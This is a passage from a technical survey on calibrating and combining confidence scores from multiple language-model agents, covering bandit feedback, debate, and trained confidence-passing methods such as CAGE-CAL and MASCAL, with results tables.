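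*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. It assumes that the chance of preferring the first is 1/(1 + exp(−(u₁ − u₂))), where u₁ and u₂ are the answers' utilities. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance. Because the chance depends only on the difference in utility, a router trained this way can learn that one model is better than another without learning whether either is likely to be right.

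Confidence is more useful once a model has already answered. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) reports that cascades, which rely on confidence, have cut the use of the strongest model by up to 82.5%. Their confidence threshold is set in advance, but a bandit could learn it, using the weak model's confidence as part of the context.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a similar problem, in which a language model declines to answer when its confidence is too low and learns from bandit feedback. One of its confidence scores is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.74 for tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. A second score, which the paper describes as better, measures how consistently other sampled answers support the one given. Two papers from October 2026 study related decisions about when to defer to an expert. *A Query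 Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the learner correct the expert's answer, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with overloaded experts.

### Weights are not probabilities

EXP4's weights, like Hedge's, reflect whose advice earns reward, not how likely an answer is to be right. Meta-CMAB's predicted rewards are closer to probabilities, but they are weighted sums that can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the exploration bonus deliberately scores uncertain options higher than the evidence supports.

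The outcomes the coordinator has seen aren't a fair sample for calibrating an agent. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard, and an agent is right on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. If the coordinator follows this agent in 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, the agent will be right in 86% of the cases where the coordinator follows it. A calibration map fitted to those cases would leave the agent overconfident on the rest.

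Dividing by the probability of each choice, as EXP4 does, corrects this. Each hard case then counts nine times as much as each easy one, and the estimate returns to 70%. The coordinator must have recorded those probabilities, and none can be zero. If it never follows the agent on hard cases, it cannot estimate by reweighting how well the agent would have done on them.

Wang and Qiao (2024), in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback*, apply the same idea to classification with many classes. If their system guesses a class with probability 0.2, a correct guess counts as five examples of that class and a wrong guess counts as none. On average, this gives the same totals as knowing every label. They use this weighting to train a classifier and to produce sets of plausible answers that contain the true one at a chosen rate, say 90%, within each class. Under certain conditions,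 the error in that rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This guarantee is weaker than calibration because it doesn't give the probability of each answer in the set.

A coordinator that needs calibrated probabilities can instead collect full feedback on a small random sample of cases. Checking every agent's answer in 2% of 10,000 cases gives 200 jointly labelled cases, enough to fit a temperature or a simple stacking formula. A bandit chooses which agent to trust in the other 98%.

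## Language-model agents that state and exchange confidence

In the methods so far, each agent returns one score and never sees the other agents' answers. With language models, a coordinator can get several different confidence scores from the same model, and the models can read one another's answers and change their own before the coordinator decides.

### Three kinds of score

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. For instance, the prompt in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) includes an instruction to give a number between 0.0 and 1.0 after the answer. This works with any model, including those whose owners withhold token probabilities, but the stated numbers tend to bunch near the maximum.

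If token probabilities are available, the coordinator can use those instead. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with its length, so researchers usually average over the tokens. The average still favours answers that the model would give to almost any question. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) therefore subtracts the log-probability of the same answer to a blank question. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 to the real question and 0.5 to a blank one, the corrected score is ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. This score isn't a probability, so it needs a calibration map to convert it into one.

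The third option is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. The usual measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which ignores how the remaining samples are distributed. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (2025) gives an example with ten possible answers. In one case, the top two answers get 50% and 49% of the samples. In the other, the top answer gets 50% and the remaining nine get about 5.6% each. The top answer's share is the same in both cases, but its lead over the second answer is 1 percentage point in the first and about 44 in the second. No measure of agreement can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

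These scores can be weak guides on long tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Confidence taken from the agents' own responses did not consistently beat an estimate based only on the current step number.

Each kind of score needs its own calibration map, and scores stated after discussion need additional maps, because an agent that states 0.8 after reading nine answers that agree with it gives the coordinator different evidence from one that states 0.8 on its own.

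### ReConcile and Collaborative Calibration

In *ReConcile* (2023), several different language models discuss a question over a few rounds. Each model first gives an answer, an explanation and a stated confidence. In later rounds, it receives the other models' answers, explanations and confidence, and can keep or change its own answer. A confidence-weighted vote then determines the final answer.

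ReConcile rescales the models' confidence scores before the vote because the models nearly always state high confidence. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, the weighted vote outperformed both a plain majority vote and following the most confident model.

However, rescaling can let one agent outvote two others that agree, which can't happen with two options and unscaled scores. If rescaling turns 0.95 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.3, agent A from the earlier three-agent example would beat B and C by 0.8 to 0.6, although B and C are right in 78% of such splits. ReConcile also applies the same rescaling to every model, so it can't correct a model that is more overconfident than the rest.

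Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, use discussion to improve the confidence score itself. Their method, Collaborative Calibration, has two stages:

1. "Expert" agents answer independently. They run on three different models and use different techniques, such as writing a program or searching the web. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and records how many agents gave each one.
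2. A new set of agents, all running on GPT-3.5, takes over these answers in the same proportions. Each agent argues for its assigned answer, and the agents rate one another's arguments. Each then reads one argument for its answer and one against, votes again and states a new confidence. The majority answer wins, and its confidence is the average of the new scores.

The table compares this with a simpler method that also uses GPT-3.5, samples six answers and combines the agreement among them with the model's stated confidence. Lower values are better throughout.

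| | GSM8K | TriviaQA | SciQ | AmbigQA | DateUnd | Biz-Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, discussion | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.132 |
| ECE, six samples | 0.657 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Brier, discussion | 0.213 | 0.062 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Brier, six samples | 0.620 | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.162 | 0.201 |

Discussion had the lower ECE on five of the six tasks but the lower Brier score on only two. On SciQ and AmbigQA, its confidence scores were closer to its accuracy on average, but they may have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The large gain in school mathematics (GSM8K) may be due as much to the agents' ability to run programs as to their discussion.

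### What discussion does to stated confidence

Measuring what discussion itself contributes requires comparing it with revision in isolation. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) made this comparison in *The Cost of Consensus*. Each team consisted of ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5, Ministral 3 or Llama 3.1, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The teams answered school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard).

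Every agent answered alone in the first round and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. It then revised its answer twice under one of three conditions. In debate, it saw the answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning of the other nine agents. In isolation, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone has an effect. The most common answer became the final answer, and ties went to the answer with the highest total confidence.

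After debate on GSM-Hard, Ministral's mean confidence was 98.1, but only 14.4% of its answers were right. Ministral was also overconfident in isolation, with a mean confidence of 97.9 and 37.3% of its answers right. In three of the six combinations of model and question set, the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller after debate than after isolated revision.

Discrimination worsened more consistently. The table shows how much higher mean confidence was for right answers than for wrong ones, in points out of 100.

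| | Isolation | Debate | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 5.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Debate narrowed the gap in all six rows. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to agents conforming to one another, but unrelated text narrowed the gap at least as much in four of the rows. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from filling the prompt with others' reasoning, regardless of its topic.

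Recalibration can't fix this, because a calibration map would lower nearly all of Ministral's scores to about 0.14, which would be right on average but would hardly help anyone decide which answers to trust. Even in the first round, before any discussion, between 78.5% and 95.6% of each model's scores were exactly 100, so breaking ties by total confidence was often close to arbitrary.

Agreement also became less informative. When Qwen agents debated MMLU-Hard questions, on average 90.1% of them ended up with the same answer, but the team was right 60.7% of the time. When they worked in isolation, 81.7% agreed and the team was right 66.7% of the time.

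Ten copies of one small model are a hard test for debate, because they share the same weaknesses and have little new information to exchange. Using a larger model may not help by itself, since a preliminary test with a version of Qwen four times as large found even more conformity. But the study did not include frontier models, models trained for extended reasoning, or teams of different models.

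### Why the same vote share can mean different things

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, studied mixed groups. They paired four open models from different families with five prompting styles, which gave 20 possible agents. The agents communicated in one of five patterns:

- **Independent:** nobody sees another agent's answer.
- **Debate:** everyone answers, reads all the other answers and then revises.
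- **Chain:** the agents answer in turn, and each reads all the earlier answers.
- **Hub and spoke:** one agent reads everyone else's answers before giving its own.
- **Tree:** agents answer in layers, and each agent above the bottom layer reads two answers from the layer below.

In every pattern, the most common answer wins. Its vote share is a natural measure of confidence, but it can be too high or too low.

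Huang and colleagues call the first failure diversity-induced underconfidence. Suppose fifteen agents solve a mathematics problem independently. Six get 42, and the other nine get nine different numbers. The vote share for 42 is only 0.4, but six agents are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, so 42 is probably right.

The second is communication-induced overconfidence. Suppose the first agent in a chain repeats a popular myth and eleven of the next fourteen follow that agent. The myth's vote share is then 0.8, although the group may have little more evidence than one agent. In the experiments, vote share was too low when independent agents answered GSM8K and too high when chains of agents answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

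Average accuracy can hide how communication changes agents' answers. On TruthfulQA, 31.7% of the answers that agents got right alone became wrong when they communicated in a chain, while 9.5% of the wrong ones became right. Accuracy still rose by 0.6 points because the agents had initially been wrong on most of the questions. The coordinator receives a vote for the winning answer whether an agent was corrected or misled.

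Communication also made agents more likely to be right or wrong together. For two agents from different families with different prompts, the correlation was about 0.35 when they worked independently, similar to the correlations between separately trained models described earlier. It rose to about 0.47 in a debate and 0.53 in a chain. By the earlier formula for effective votes, fifteen agents would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes when working independently, but only 1.8 in a chain. Sharing a prompting style added only 0.01 to the correlation, so giving copies of one model different instructions does little to make their errors independent. Sharing a model family added 0.10, but Huang and colleagues also report that this factor explains none of the variation between pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that large.

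Their remedy, CAGE-CAL, is a form of stacking that takes communication into account. For each question, it

1. takes the group's actual run and a second run in which the same agents answer independently;
2. represents each run as a network of agents, with links that record who saw whose answer and how often two agents were right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions;
3. groups agents that share a model family, a prompting style, an answer or a source of information;
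4. uses a neural network to turn each run into a list of numbers, and subtracts one list from the other to measure what communication changed;
5. estimates from all of this the probability that the group's answer is right.

The coordinator trains this calibrator on labelled questions, without changing the agents. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks and five patterns.

| | ECE (percentage points) | AUROC |
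|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with Platt scaling | 8.2 | 0.728 |
| Confidence from a language-model judge | 23.8 | 0.706 |
| The same judge, told the pattern | 23.6 | 0.713 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, trained on features of the disagreement | 7.1 | 0.735 |
| CAGE-CAL | 5.6 | 0.836 |

Platt scaling removed more than half of the expected calibration error (ECE) but could not change the ranking. When another language model read the answers and estimated the chance that the group was right, its estimates had a higher ECE than the raw vote share. CAGE-CAL also worked on patterns missing from its training data, with an ECE of 6.6 points compared with 15.8 for DiscoUQ-LLM.

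The comparison with an independent run contributed little. A version that used only the actual run already had an AUROC of 0.813, and the second run raised it to 0.819. A coordinator could leave it out where it costs extra. (In a debate it costs nothing, because the first round is an independent run.)

Some of CAGE-CAL's advantage may also come from information about the kind of task rather than from communication. Its inputs include a numerical summary of each answer's content, which could reveal the kind of task and therefore how hard it is. Its largest gain in AUROC over DiscoUQ-LLM, from 0.659 to 0.905, was on BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes 23 kinds of task.

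Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated scores to choose among the five patterns' answers to each question. This raised accuracy from 65.2% for the best single pattern to 67.2%, but it requires running all five.

### Combining scores from before and after a debate

When two agents debate, the coordinator can record each agent's answer and confidence score before and after the debate, which gives four answer-score pairs. Elahi and colleagues use all four, whereas taking only one agent's final answer and score discards the other three.

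The scores first pass through calibration maps. A gate then accepts an agent's new answer only if the debate raised its log-odds by more than a threshold. Otherwise the agent keeps its original answer and score. A log-odds pool with weights of 1 combines the resulting answers and scores. If the two answers agree, the pool adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it selects the answer with the higher score and computes the confidence from the difference between the two log-odds.

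Suppose the threshold is 0.3. Agent 1 answers "yes" at 0.7 before the debate and at 0.8 after it. The log-odds of its stated confidence rise by 0.54, so the gate keeps the new score. Agent 2 starts with "no" at 0.75 and switches to "yes" at 0.78. The log-odds of its stated confidence rise by only 0.17, so the gate restores its original "no" at 0.75. The combined answer is "yes" with a confidence of 0.57. If agent 2 had said "yes" at 0.75 both before and after the debate, the combined confidence would have been 0.92.

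That 0.92 assumes independent evidence, which is doubtful after a debate. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount w fitted to labelled cases. The fitted value was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would lower 0.92 to 0.83. In the idealised formula from the section on shared information, a weight of 0.65 for two agents corresponds to a correlation of 0.54. (The fitted discount could also be absorbing some remaining overconfidence in the individual scores.)

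For the main method, the discount reduced ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It does not change the answers or the ranking of the scores.

The experiments covered 30 combinations of model pair and dataset, using fourteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The main measure was AUARC, the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are discarded step by step. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the better single agent, using stated confidence. "Weighted vote" means a vote of all four answers, each with a learned weight.

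| | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | yes-or-no questions | stance of a text | stance of a text | hate speech | college subjects |
| Ordinary debate | −1.5 | −2.2 | −5.1 | −8.4 | +8.4 |
| Debate only if the agents disagree | +2.5 | +0.9 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +2.1 |
| Weighted vote | +7.1 | −2.5 | −2.6 | +0.3 | +12.5 |
| Gate and combination | +7.6 | +7.8 | +2.7 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

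Ordinary debate made the confidence scores less useful on four of the five tasks and helped only on MMLU. The gated method improved the scores on all five, although the weighted vote did much better on MMLU. The gains were mainly in confidence rather than in the answers. With stated confidence, the gated method's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.9 points below the better single agent's to 3.4 points above it.

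Removing either step made the method clearly worse, as when only the scores from before the debate were combined. Debate can thus give the coordinator useful evidence, provided that the answers given after it don't automatically replace the original ones. The study covers only two agents and one exchange, so it doesn't show whether one shared discount would be enough for ten agents in a chain.

### Training agents to use confidence in a debate

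Another approach is to change the agents. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier theoretical model that explains why ordinary debate so often fails to beat a majority vote. In that model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one to an answer's count each time it receives that answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total count.

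Suppose all five agents have six counts for the right answer and four for wrong ones, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. On average, three of their next five answers will be right, which brings each agent's counts to nine and six and leaves its belief in the right answer at 60%. More rounds can move that belief up or down in a single debate, but the average across debates stays at 60%.

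Weighting answers in proportion to the agents' confidence can change this. If right answers have an average weight of 1.2 and wrong ones 0.8, the counts become 9.6 and 5.6, and the belief in the right answer rises to about 63%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises when confident answers are more likely to be right.

This condition requires confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. An agent that states 0.9 on every easy question and 0.5 on every hard one may be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not move a debate towards either right or wrong answers. If wrong answers have higher confidence than right ones, as they did across the models in Armstrong's programming tests, the same reasoning implies that the debate will drift towards the wrong answer.

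Zhu and colleagues train language-model agents with reinforcement learning. An agent earns reward for a right answer and for a confidence score with a low log loss. It trains on debates in which it sees other agents' scores, so it can learn when to defer to them. All five agents in a debate are copies of one model.

They also propose a change that needs no training. Instead of starting the debate with five random answers, the coordinator samples ten and keeps five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91% for Qwen 2.5 and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1.

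The table shows accuracy in percent. The training data did not include GPQA or ARC-Challenge. "Trained to choose" means the agents were trained to pick the best answer, with no reward for calibrated confidence.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | GPQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 (7B)** | | | | |
| Majority vote | 90.8 | 76.4 | 33.5 | 88.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7 | 72.7 | 33.9 | 88.2 |
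| Diverse start | 92.0 | 74.3 | 33.4 | 88.4 |
| Diverse start, trained to choose | 89.3 | 75.2 | 35.3 | 88.9 |
| Diverse start, trained confidence | 93.2 | 76.9 | 36.1 | 89.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 (8B)** | | | | |
| Majority vote | 87.0 | 71.1 | 29.0 | 83.2 |
| Ordinary debate | 85.0 | 68.0 | 31.6 | 80.2 |
| Diverse start | 86.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 | 87.7 |
| Diverse start, trained to choose | 89.1 | 70.0 | 35.0 | 83.2 |
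| Diverse start, trained confidence | 89.0 | 71.3 | 35.2 | 85.4 |

Training with confidence beat the majority vote in every column, but not all of that gain comes from confidence. Compared with training agents only to choose, it changed scores by −0.1 to +3.9 points, and by less than one point on GPQA.

A diverse start did better than ordinary debate in every case except GPQA with Qwen, but it did worse than a majority vote on MMLU with both models, possibly because it distorts the vote share. If seven of ten sampled answers are X and the other three differ from X and from each other, the five most varied answers include X only twice, so its share drops from 70% to 40%. A coordinator that uses this method should measure agreement on the original ten answers.

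### Passing confidence to the next agent

Agents often divide a task instead of debating the same question. For example, one agent finds who directed a film, and the next uses the name to find where that person was born. If the first answer is wrong, the second agent needs some warning. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents MASCAL, a method that trains the first (upstream) agent to give that warning and the second (downstream) agent to act on it.

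After answering, the upstream agent writes a short analysis of how reliable its answer is. The system then compares the raw numbers that the model assigns to two designated tokens, H and L, and converts the difference into a probability:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_H − z_L))).

A difference of 1.4, for example, gives a confidence c of 0.80. Training rewards right answers and confidence with a low Brier score, and also adjusts c directly to reduce log loss. This direct adjustment would not be possible if the model wrote out a percentage in words, because it would have to pick discrete tokens.

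Once the upstream agent is trained, Fan and colleagues freeze it and train the downstream agent on its reports. To find out which downstream decisions depend on the upstream score, they hide the score and measure how much the probability of each token changes. They give more weight in training to tokens whose probabilities change more.

All the agents in the tests started as copies of Qwen3-8B. In a handoff, one agent passed a partial result to the next. In fusion, two agents investigated the same sub-question and a third used both reports. In review, one agent checked another's complete answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three datasets. The last two rows show the same trained system's accuracy when the researchers hid the upstream confidence or replaced it with random numbers.

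| | Handoff | Fusion | Review (logic) | Review (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained agent | 50.5 | 50.5 | 71.5 | 72.8 |
| Trained group, no confidence | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| MASCAL | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |

Without a confidence score, dividing the work in a handoff was worse than leaving it to one agent, but with a trained score it was 8.5 points better. Hiding the score removed most of the gain in handoff and fusion but had little effect in review, where the second agent can check the reasoning for itself. In review, random scores did more harm than hiding the score because the downstream agent had learned to rely on the score.

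Even after training, sharing a confidence score can be worse than sharing none. When Fan and colleagues removed the direct adjustment of c from the downstream agent's training, accuracy in fusion fell to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of the group that shared no confidence. In the same tests, Zhu and colleagues' method beat that group only in the handoff, but they had designed it for agents that debate the same question.

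MASCAL also worked on longer chains than it was trained on, though less well. On questions that needed four steps, it got 20.2% right, compared with 17.2% without confidence, and its Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.674. But giving every answer a confidence of 0.202 would have produced a better Brier score, 0.161. Its confidence scores still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, so the problem was calibration.

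Lin and colleagues point out that calibrating each step doesn't determine how likely the whole chain is to succeed. If two steps are each right 80% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases when their errors are independent, 80% when their errors always coincide, and 60% when they never do. Multiplying the steps' scores is therefore not enough, and the final agent needs to learn a probability for the final answer, as it does in MASCAL.

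### What remains without retraining

Zhu and colleagues' agents are copies that learned from debating one another, and MASCAL's downstream agent learns from the reports of one particular upstream agent, so neither system's agents are trained independently. A coordinator that works with models from several companies usually can't train them this way.

Independently trained models could still use the half of MASCAL that trains the upstream agent. That agent learns to state its confidence only from whether its answers are right or wrong, before it is paired with a downstream agent, so each owner could train its model this way separately. If the scores are calibrated, a downstream agent that learned to use one owner's reports might also be able to use another's, but Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

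Showing calibrated scores to agents not trained to use them has mixed results. Fan and colleagues tested an earlier method, ConfMAD, which calculates confidence from token probabilities and then calibrates it. It did worse than the trained group without confidence in all four settings, but that comparison mixes the effects of confidence and training. ConfMAD's agents were probably untrained, which would make an untrained group the fairer comparison. Compared with that group, ConfMAD scored 5.3 points higher in handoff, 6.4 higher in fusion and 2.8 higher in logic review, but 7.9 lower in mathematics review.

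The coordinator can also act on the scores itself, for example by ordering another search whenever the calibrated score falls below 0.6. MASCAL's downstream agents learned to do something similar, searching more when upstream confidence was low. The benefit may be modest. When Fan and colleagues sent the least confident 20% of final answers back for another round, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points in both handoff and fusion, although rechecking a random 20% gained almost nothing.

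For debates, the gate and discount of Elahi and colleagues require labelled cases but use only the models' answers and scores. CAGE-CAL requires more labelled data, and its confidence measure uses token probabilities, which some model owners withhold. Both methods require a record of each agent's answer before it saw the other agents' answers, because nobody can reconstruct these initial answers from the final ones.

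A coordinator without labelled cases can't fit any of these corrections, so it is safer to base its decision on the independent answers. Debate raised the accuracy of individual agents by 2.8 to 7.4 points on all five of Huang and colleagues' benchmarks, but the group's vote varied much less in accuracy than in calibration between patterns. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated revision.
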